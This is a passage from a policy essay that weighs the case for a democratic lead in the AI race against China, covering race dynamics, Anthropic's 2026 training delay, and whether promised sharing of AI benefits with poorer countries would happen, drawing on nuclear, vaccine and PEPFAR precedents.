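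No democracy has used such tools against its own citizens on anything like this scale. The system ran on much weaker AI than exists today and needed thousands of officers to collect data and make arrests. Powerful AI could do much of the officers' work and could read every message as well as count phone calls. The fear that China's government would use AI to make its rule permanent is therefore an extrapolation from what it has already done.

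This evidence settles the comparison for people in China, and very nearly for people in Taiwan, which Beijing wants to rule. It is a weaker guide to how China would treat Kenya or Brazil, which it has shown no sign of wanting to govern. Those countries would be comparing two foreign powers, neither of which would answer to their voters. The comparison also leaves out a world in which neither China nor America could dominate, which might be better than domination by either, even if Chinese domination would be much worse than American domination.

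### A race that nobody wins

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark mainly objects to the claim that an American lead would prevent the worst outcome. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, the country that builds one first loses control of it, and everyone suffers. Tegmark calls this a suicide race, unlike an ordinary arms race, in which the winner is better off than the loser. He thinks the American and Chinese governments each have a selfish reason to stop their own companies from building such systems, even if they do not trust each other. They could still compete over AI tools that people can control.

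The objection depends on how hard the control problem is. Amodei thinks that good choices by developers and governments can make the risks "very small", and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland thinks that getting the risks that low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Winning the race is worth something if Amodei is right, but a country that races to the end probably gets nothing if Lifland is.

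An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. A world led by democracies scores 100, a world led by the rival scores 20, and a catastrophe in which everyone loses control of AI scores 0. Without a catastrophe, democracies have a 90 per cent chance of leading if they race and 60 per cent if they hold back. Before counting the risk of catastrophe, racing has an expected score of 92 (90 per cent of 100 plus 10 per cent of 20) and holding back has an expected score of 68. Multiplying each figure by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives the results below.

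| Invented case | Risk of catastrophe if democracies race | Risk if they hold back | Value of racing | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing adds no danger | 5% | 5% | 87.4 | 64.6 |
| Racing adds a lot of danger | 35% | 5% | 59.8 | 64.6 |
| The rival races anyway | 35% | 30% | 59.8 | 47.6 |

The rival is equally bad in every row, but the best choice changes. With these scores, racing stops being worthwhile once it raises the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent. Even if the rival's rule scored 0, as bad as the catastrophe, racing would still be the wrong choice if it raised that risk above about 37 per cent.

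The last row is the advocates' best answer to Tegmark. If China would race whatever the United States did, the United States would reduce the danger only a little by holding back alone, and would lose much of its chance to lead. Tegmark's argument therefore works best when both countries hold back, either by treaty or because each sees the danger on its own.

### Whether the contest creates the danger

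Other critics think that governments make a race more likely by talking as if they were already in one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in 2018 that the language of an AI race could do harm even if no race existed. A government that believes it is behind has a reason to cut corners on safety and keep its research secret. Its rival sees the secrecy and the spending, and concludes that it is behind too.

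Situational Awareness provides some support for this. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI, so he did not think it had yet. He still wanted Washington to treat superintelligence as a matter of national security, lock down the laboratories and build AI for American defence. Chinese officials could hardly have missed a mobilisation on that scale. The resulting contest would have made the early stages of superintelligence as dangerous as he predicted and given each side a strong incentive to strike first.

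His answer is that China would have recognised the importance of AI anyway, because its leaders could see the progress and the profits for themselves. This is plausible, since the Chinese government had already published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But wanting a large AI industry does not commit a government to a race for superintelligence, and American policy may influence whether China enters one. As with Bismarck, one side's fears are unlikely to be the main cause of the other's ambition, but they can affect its timing and strengthen the people who want to act on it.

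Company leaders can create the same trap without governments. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk, who said he joined the race because it would happen without him. If the head of every company reasons this way, each will treat the others' decisions to build superintelligence as evidence that nobody can prevent it.

### What the argument would justify

If all four steps are sound and racing adds little danger, the United States and its allies would be justified in resisting China, but not in setting terms for neutral countries unless those countries' actions would help China dominate. Reselling thousands of restricted chips to China might help it dominate, but buying a Chinese system to run a tax office almost certainly would not.

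Action against a threat can easily harm people who threaten nobody, as it did in New Guinea. In November 1884 a British commodore told about 50 Papuan chiefs that the protectorate would secure their land against "evil-disposed men". In return, they could never punish a white person themselves and had to report offenders to the British. The Papuans lost authority on their own land, although the dangers came from Germany and white settlers.

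Derby had suggested something much less intrusive the year before. He warned other governments that Britain would consider a foreign settlement in New Guinea unfriendly. He also offered to station officials there with power over British subjects only, backed by a stronger naval presence, if the Australian colonies paid for the officials. His plan might not have deterred Bismarck, but it would have dealt with the lawless Australians without claiming authority over Papuans. A similar policy for AI would begin by regulating what American companies sell to repressive governments, before restricting what neutral countries may buy.

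The proposed treaty with China has a similar problem. Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement. They would add other powerful states as necessary and could sanction countries that refused to join. A Kenyan might reasonably ask why two foreign governments should decide how much AI her country can develop. The best answer is that an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger Kenyans wherever somebody built it, and that the two leading powers would have to obey the same limits, whereas Britain never accepted the rules it imposed on its colonies. But the council would also decide when to relax the limits, and a country without a seat would have to trust it.

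### How American companies have used their lead

Advocates also say that a lead gives its holder room to be cautious, a claim first tested in 2026. In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and protect the model's weights from theft. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to projects such as alignment, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models.

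*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of why he called six weeks "very substantial". He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller figure. Lifland reports a median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, and it can use what it learns in the model it trains in January. Three days is less than 2 per cent of a six-month lead, so Anthropic has given up almost none of the American advantage if only time is counted.

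But Lifland's estimate covers only how much later dangerous systems arrive and leaves out how much safer they are when they do. If better security stops China from stealing the weights, it protects the whole lead, and more than 100 people working on safety might achieve something that a pause would not.

The waiting periods would make more difference. If Anthropic's 14-day rule applied the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the project expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Even if that requirement began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, the project's median estimates are delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. All these figures are very uncertain.

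In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the shorter wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the companies should stop altogether. He assumes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach extreme capabilities, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

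The present American lead is probably large enough to allow the 60-to-90-day wait, even if China did not slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Even a short delay would put Anthropic at a disadvantage because it competes with other American companies, and a longer lead over China would not change that. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's own strategy of trying to stay at the front so that others will copy its safety practices also encourages them to race.

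A national lead makes caution possible, but somebody still has to make the leading companies slow down together. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to begin with American regulation, without waiting for an agreement with China. There is still a larger disagreement about whether a lead would give enough time to make superintelligence safe. A lead of several months allows a delay of several months, but if the work takes many years, no lead that anyone forecasts would be long enough.

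### When the rival falls behind

Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb joined the project because they feared that Germany would get one first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned any serious attempt. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos because his reason for being there no longer applied. Almost everyone else stayed, some because they now wanted to end the war with Japan.

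Advocates of an American lead in AI could guard against this by saying now what they will do if they get it. Anthropic, which hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, could publicly support a law that takes effect once independent testers put the lead at 12 months. Every American company would then have to use six of those months for safety work before building anything more capable. If the lead arrived and the companies refused to slow down, the claim that a lead makes companies more cautious would have proved false.

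Washington could test the claim of inevitability sooner by offering China a trial in which each country's inspectors monitored the chips in one of the other's data centres. A Chinese refusal would strengthen Aschenbrenner's case, especially if the offer came with an American pause. If China accepted and the inspectors could reliably tell a banned training run from ordinary use, the United States would have much less reason to treat the race as unavoidable. Outside evaluators would still have to judge whether anyone could control the systems that the race would produce.

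## Whether the promised sharing would come

Most countries have no part in the contest between the United States and China. They would gain more from new medicines and faster growth than from either side's victory. Advocates of a democratic lead say these countries would share its benefits, so the plan's value to most of the world depends on whether that sharing happens.

### What the advocates promise

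Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the most specific forecasts. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He also describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year, about twice as fast as several East Asian economies grew in the late twentieth century. Half of that growth would come from using AI to make better economic decisions, and half from the spread of new technology.

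| Source | What | For whom | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024, on poverty | Perhaps half of AI's health benefits | The poorest countries | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | None |
| Amodei, 2024, on the entente strategy | The benefits of powerful AI | A widening group of countries | As the coalition grows | Support for its strategy to promote democracy |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | The peaceful benefits of superintelligence | China and other adversaries | Once an American victory is clear | Accepting safety rules and limits on the technology's spread |
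| MacAskill, for Forethought | 10 per cent of the project's equity | Countries in good standing | No payment date | No unapproved frontier training and no attacks on members |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Faster spread of AI's benefits | Mainly coalition members | No date | Meeting the coalition's standards |

Amodei says that 20 per cent annual growth, which he presents as a dream scenario, would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. That estimate is slightly too optimistic. He puts African income at about $2,000 a head, and China's is about $13,000. At 20 per cent a year, closing that gap would take just over ten years, or nearly twelve if the population keeps growing by 2.5 per cent a year.

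The table's first two rows come from the same essay, and they conflict. In his chapter on poverty, Amodei writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI did little for the developing world. In the next chapter, he makes the benefits of AI a reward for supporting the coalition. A malaria cure can't be both aid and a reward in Niger, whose military government expelled American troops in 2024. If Nigeriens get the cure whatever their government does, it gives that government no reason to support the coalition, but if the coalition withholds it, people will die because of a foreign policy they did not choose.

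### Nigeria's share

MacAskill's is the only promise with a fixed share. His plan would divide half of the reserved 10 per cent equally among the countries in good standing, and half by population. If there are N such countries, and one of them has a fraction p of their combined population, its percentage of the project's equity is:

5 ÷ N + 5 × p

Nigeria is poor and has about 240 million people. If all 184 United Nations members outside the nine founders are in good standing, they have about 7.5 billion people, of whom 3.2 per cent are Nigerian. Nigeria's share is then 5 ÷ 184 plus 5 × 0.032, or about 0.19 per cent. The United States would hold 52 per cent, about 280 times as much in total and 190 times as much per person.

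The founders would have to invest in proportion to their equity, however, while Nigeria would apparently get its shares free. The value of those shares would depend on profits that nobody can predict. If the project paid out $1 trillion in a year, Nigeria would receive about $1.9 billion, or $8 a person. If it paid out $100 trillion, not far below the world's present output, Nigerians would get about $780 each, more than half of what their economy now produces per person.

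The equal half of the formula favours tiny states. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would receive some $27,000 per inhabitant from the same $1 trillion that would give each Nigerian $8. A larger population-weighted portion would fix this.

It would be harder to settle when anyone gets paid. The draft treaty does not list profit distribution as a major decision, so a simple majority could decide to reinvest all profits in larger training runs, and the United States would have that majority. The draft also promises countries in good standing "a fair share of newly-valuable resources" but does not define a fair share.

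A country could receive everything on this list and still end up poorer if AI took its people's jobs. Eight dollars a year would not compensate a Nigerian for losing a job. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* warns that AI could take over the labour-intensive work in which many poor countries now have an advantage.

### Why a promise may not survive success

A government usually keeps an expensive promise because it would lose something by breaking it. Suppose sharing AI's benefits costs the leading state 10 a year but brings it 4 in trade and goodwill, for a net cost of 6. If other countries can respond to a broken promise by imposing losses of 8 a year, the leader does better to keep it. Now suppose the leader gains a decisive advantage and the others can impose losses of only 1 a year. It would save 5 a year by breaking the promise, and everyone could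 have predicted this when the promise was made.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. They describe a power shift problem, which is that a penalty that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer and stronger. They also describe a type shift problem, which is that a government's aims can change. Voters may replace the leaders who made the promise, or the leaders may want different things once they have overwhelming power.

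A promise to share is harder to keep than a promise not to attack, because the leader can refrain from attacking by doing nothing but has to keep sharing through every budget and election. If it stops, the recipients may be worse off than if it had never started because, as GovAI points out, countries that had planned around the benefits would be left more vulnerable and dependent.

Greater wealth would also make sharing easier for the leader to afford. If AI multiplied American output by ten, the United States could fund every health programme it has ever run abroad with a small share of its income. Sharing could therefore continue despite the commitment problem, but the recipients would have to rely on the leader's goodwill.

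Britain's subjects were in that position when they waited for self-government, because Britain had made the promise and also judged when to keep it. The Government of India Act of 1919 promised Indians gradual progress towards self-government, but said that only Parliament could decide "the time and manner of each advance". British ministers repeatedly said after 1882 that their occupation of Egypt would be temporary, but the last troops did not leave until June 1956.

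In 1916 the United States Congress promised the Philippines independence once the islands had a stable government, which left the date to Washington. An act of 1934 instead set a ten-year transition, and the Philippines became independent on schedule on 4 July 1946, despite a Japanese occupation in between. The United States kept the promise partly because it had a fixed date and partly because American farmers wanted protection from Philippine sugar, which gave powerful people there an interest in keeping it.

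### Atoms for Peace

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States has already made a bargain like this work with nuclear technology, and he calls it the only approach with a record of success. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes Atoms for Peace as a model for AI, as Amodei does. Nuclear precedents are common in this field. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from them.

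President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace to the United Nations in December 1953. Countries that accepted inspections and limits on weapons would get civilian nuclear technology. He wanted the nuclear powers to contribute uranium to a common bank, and he promised electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world". The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but the bank never became important. The United States preferred agreements with individual countries, and it trained their scientists and supplied research reactors to more than 20 of them.

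Hospitals did get radioactive isotopes for diagnosing and treating cancer, and plant breeders used radiation to develop hardier crops. But most of the nuclear electricity went to places that already had plenty of power. Africa still has only one working nuclear power station, Koeberg in South Africa.

Hatz writes in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* that the programme also sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases. India is the best-known example. Canada helped it build a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and used it in May 1974 in a nuclear explosion that it called peaceful.

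The United States then tightened its terms, even for deals it had already made. In 1963 it had agreed to fuel the Tarapur power station, north of Bombay, for 30 years. A 1978 law barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection. India refused, and American deliveries stopped. The United States had a good reason to change its mind, but India had built a power station around the original promise. India was able to get fuel from France instead in 1982. If a single coalition controlled the best AI, a country in India's position would have no other supplier.

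### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, put the nuclear bargain into law. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy. It also commits members to help others develop it if they are able, with particular attention to developing countries. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament. Neither article specifies how much members must do or by when.

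The treaty has probably helped to limit the number of nuclear powers. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and only nine have it now. The disarmament pledge has a poorer record. The world had about 38,000 warheads in 1970, about 70,000 in 1986 and about 12,000 today. The big reductions came when the Cold War ended, and pressure from countries without nuclear weapons had little to do with them. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

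Countries without the bomb had a rare chance to press for more in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended and its members had to decide whether to renew it. They extended it permanently, and the nuclear powers agreed to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators met that deadline, but the American Senate rejected the ban in 1999, and it has never come into force.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, took all nine nuclear-armed states to the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. In 2016 the judges dismissed the cases against those three without ruling on whether they had met any obligation to negotiate.

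The nuclear powers got what they most wanted, while the other members got much less than they had hoped. The lesson for an AI treaty is to avoid open-ended promises and to keep a renewal date that gives the weaker members something to bargain with.

### Vaccines and HIV treatment

Nuclear technology is dangerous to share, so medicine is a fairer test of how generous rich democracies are. COVAX, a scheme run by the World Health Organization and other bodies, aimed to supply two billion doses of Covid vaccine by the end of 2021. It shipped its billionth dose in mid-January 2022. Rich countries had signed contracts directly with manufacturers, some for several doses per inhabitant. India, whose Serum Institute was to be COVAX's main early supplier, held back exports during its own outbreak in spring 2021.

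At the end of 2021, roughly one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters of people in rich ones. Watson and colleagues estimated in The Lancet Infectious Diseases in 2022 that vaccines would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries if each had met COVAX's target of vaccinating a fifth of its people by the end of 2021. COVAX delivered nearly two billion doses before it closed at the end of 2023 and saved many lives, but many of the doses arrived after the worst of the pandemic, when demand had fallen.

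The record on HIV is better, though it began slowly. Effective combination treatment became available in rich countries in 1996, when few Africans could afford it. In 2003 President George W. Bush launched PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV and AIDS. By 2016, 20 years after the breakthrough, more than half of the world's people with HIV were on treatment. If Amodei's guess is right, AI's health benefits will spread two to four times as fast as those of one of the most successful health programmes in history.

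Fortune (2025) reports that by early 2025 PEPFAR had saved more than 26 million lives for $110 billion, which is about $4,200 a life. KFF's *Assessing PEPFAR's Health Spillover Effects Beyond HIV* found that from 2004 to 2022 death rates fell much faster in PEPFAR countries than in comparison countries, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. According to the Center for Global Development, some of the people whom American aid saved would have survived without it, because other donors or their own governments would have paid. Promises about AI need the same correction, because a medicine that would have reached Nigeria through the market anyway is not a benefit of the coalition.

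In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid. It cancelled most programmes at USAID, the government's aid agency, and planned to cut the agency's staff from thousands to about 300. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimates that American health aid fell by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, reported that distribution of preventive HIV medicines in Burundi fell by 64 per cent. The effect on deaths is harder to measure. A study in The Lancet projected 14 million extra deaths by 2030, assuming that deep cuts would last.

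PEPFAR survived, partly because Congress defended it. The World's *PEPFAR and the future of the global fight against HIV* (2025) reports that the Senate removed a $400 million cut to the programme from a spending bill in July 2025. According to Asterisk, PEPFAR still has the same legal mandate, but the administration is quickly handing responsibility to the recipient countries. Many specialists want this handover in the long run, but its speed is a problem for a country like Kenya, which turned to China for help with the gap and got a hospital grant of about $15 million, the Bush Center (2025) reports.

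In February 2025 Trump also ordered a halt to aid to South Africa, which has more people with HIV than any other country. His stated reasons, South Africa's land law and its genocide case against Israel, were unrelated to health. The US government later provided some temporary HIV funding.

The United States cut its global health programmes even though they had cost only about $12 billion a year, less than 0.2 per cent of federal spending. It was not short of money, and it did not need a decisive advantage to make the cuts. This is strong evidence against the assumption that a very rich leader would share because sharing would cost it little.

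### Cheap copies and shared growth

Defenders can answer that AI's benefits will spread more easily than vaccines did, because software costs almost nothing to copy. GovAI notes that by January 2025 people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. New medicines can also reach poorer countries sooner than they used to. American regulators approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV, in June 2025, and Eswatini and Zambia received their first doses that November. Generic manufacturers plan to sell it in poorer countries from 2027 for about $40 a year, compared with an American list price of more than $28,000.

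This is a good reply, and lenacapavir is the best evidence that Amodei's timetable is possible. But a low cost of copying helps only if the owner permits the copies. Gilead, which makes lenacapavir, licensed generic versions for 120 countries. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents on Covid vaccines, but its members agreed only to a much narrower waiver in June 2022. Advanced AI also needs chips and electricity wherever it runs, and the proposed coalition would control the chips.

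Another reply is that sharing also benefits the country that shares. Dybul (2025), who once ran PEPFAR, told Congress that the programme had made America safer and helped to create a growing market for American goods. The recipients also seem to have gained a lot economically. KFF's *Assessing PEPFAR's Economic and Educational Spillover Effects* describes an earlier analysis that associated the programme with significantly faster growth in income per person between 2004 and 2018. Asterisk credits the spread of HIV drugs with about a third of Africa's economic recovery in the 2000s.

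The argument from shared growth may become weaker just when recipients most need help. The United States gains from a prosperous Kenya because Kenyans make things Americans want and can buy American goods with the proceeds. If AI can do almost all economically useful work more cheaply, Kenyans will have much less to sell. The leader would still have some selfish reasons to help, such as stopping epidemics before they spread, but these would justify a smaller programme.

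Amodei rightly cites PEPFAR against the view that philanthropy is always useless or fraudulent. Presidents of both parties supported the programme for two decades, and it saved people who could do nothing for the United States in return. But it is weaker evidence of what a future president would do, since one administration was able to disrupt it within weeks.

### Binding the leader in advance

Giving countries shares could make the promise firmer, because they can receive them before anyone knows how valuable the shares will be. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) describes a proposed Windfall Trust for everyone alive, which would direct a percentage of the returns from advanced AI to global benefits. But ownership depends on the government that enforces it. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves. The invasion of Ukraine was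 an excellent reason, but a future government could use the same power with a worse one. Foreign shareholders would be safer if American pension funds held the same shares, because a president who cancelled the dividend would also take money from American voters.

A treaty could set amounts and dates for payments that start before the project builds AGI. A missed payment would then be obvious while other countries could still respond, though the treaty would not compel a state with a decisive advantage to pay. The guarantee might not have to be permanent. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may need reassurance only until the balance of power changes, and poorer countries could likewise use the early payments to become less dependent.

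Patell and Guest also suggest housing many American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. Brazil, for example, could hold the chips as security for an American promise to share. American companies could keep using them remotely, but Brazil could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the chips might come to seem trivial compared with the gains from cheating, and that a powerful enough state might take them back by force. The proposal also faces a political obstacle, since the United States has had a policy of keeping advanced chips out of places it does not trust.

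Hardware might reduce that mistrust. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a processor attached to an AI chip that could prove what the chip had done and limit what it would do. A host could then use American chips for medical research without being able to train a dangerous model on them. But such devices may take several years to develop, and inspectors are a poor substitute for now. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains that inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring the uranium's enrichment, but that it is much harder to tell permitted from forbidden uses of a chip.

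*Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power and benefit sharing*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, recommends sharing both the benefits of the most capable AI systems and some power over them. Sharing power would address the commitment problem directly, because recipients could defend their own share. But a leading state would be least willing to make this concession.

The most reliable benefits are those that nobody can take back, such as vaccinations and training for engineers. Dividends and cloud services are less reliable because a government can cut them off. To make its promise to share credible, a coalition could begin with irrevocable benefits, such as permanent licences to manufacture medicines and AI models that countries can run on their own computers. The models would have to be safe to release, which would exclude the most powerful AI.

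### Checking promises now

People can check whether AI developers and their governments keep smaller promises before powerful AI arrives. In 2024 the US government announced a partnership that pledged $100 million to expand access to AI in developing countries. An auditor could find out how much of that money arrived. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and they could publish a timetable and the share meant for poor countries.

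A better test would be the first important medicine designed mostly by AI. If half of the patients who need it in the poorest countries are getting it within ten years, Amodei's guess will look reasonable. Comparing countries that joined the coalition with countries that refused would be especially informative. If Kenya joined and Niger refused, for example, and a new malaria drug reached both at the same time and sold for the same price, the coalition would have shown that it does not use medicine to reward its members.
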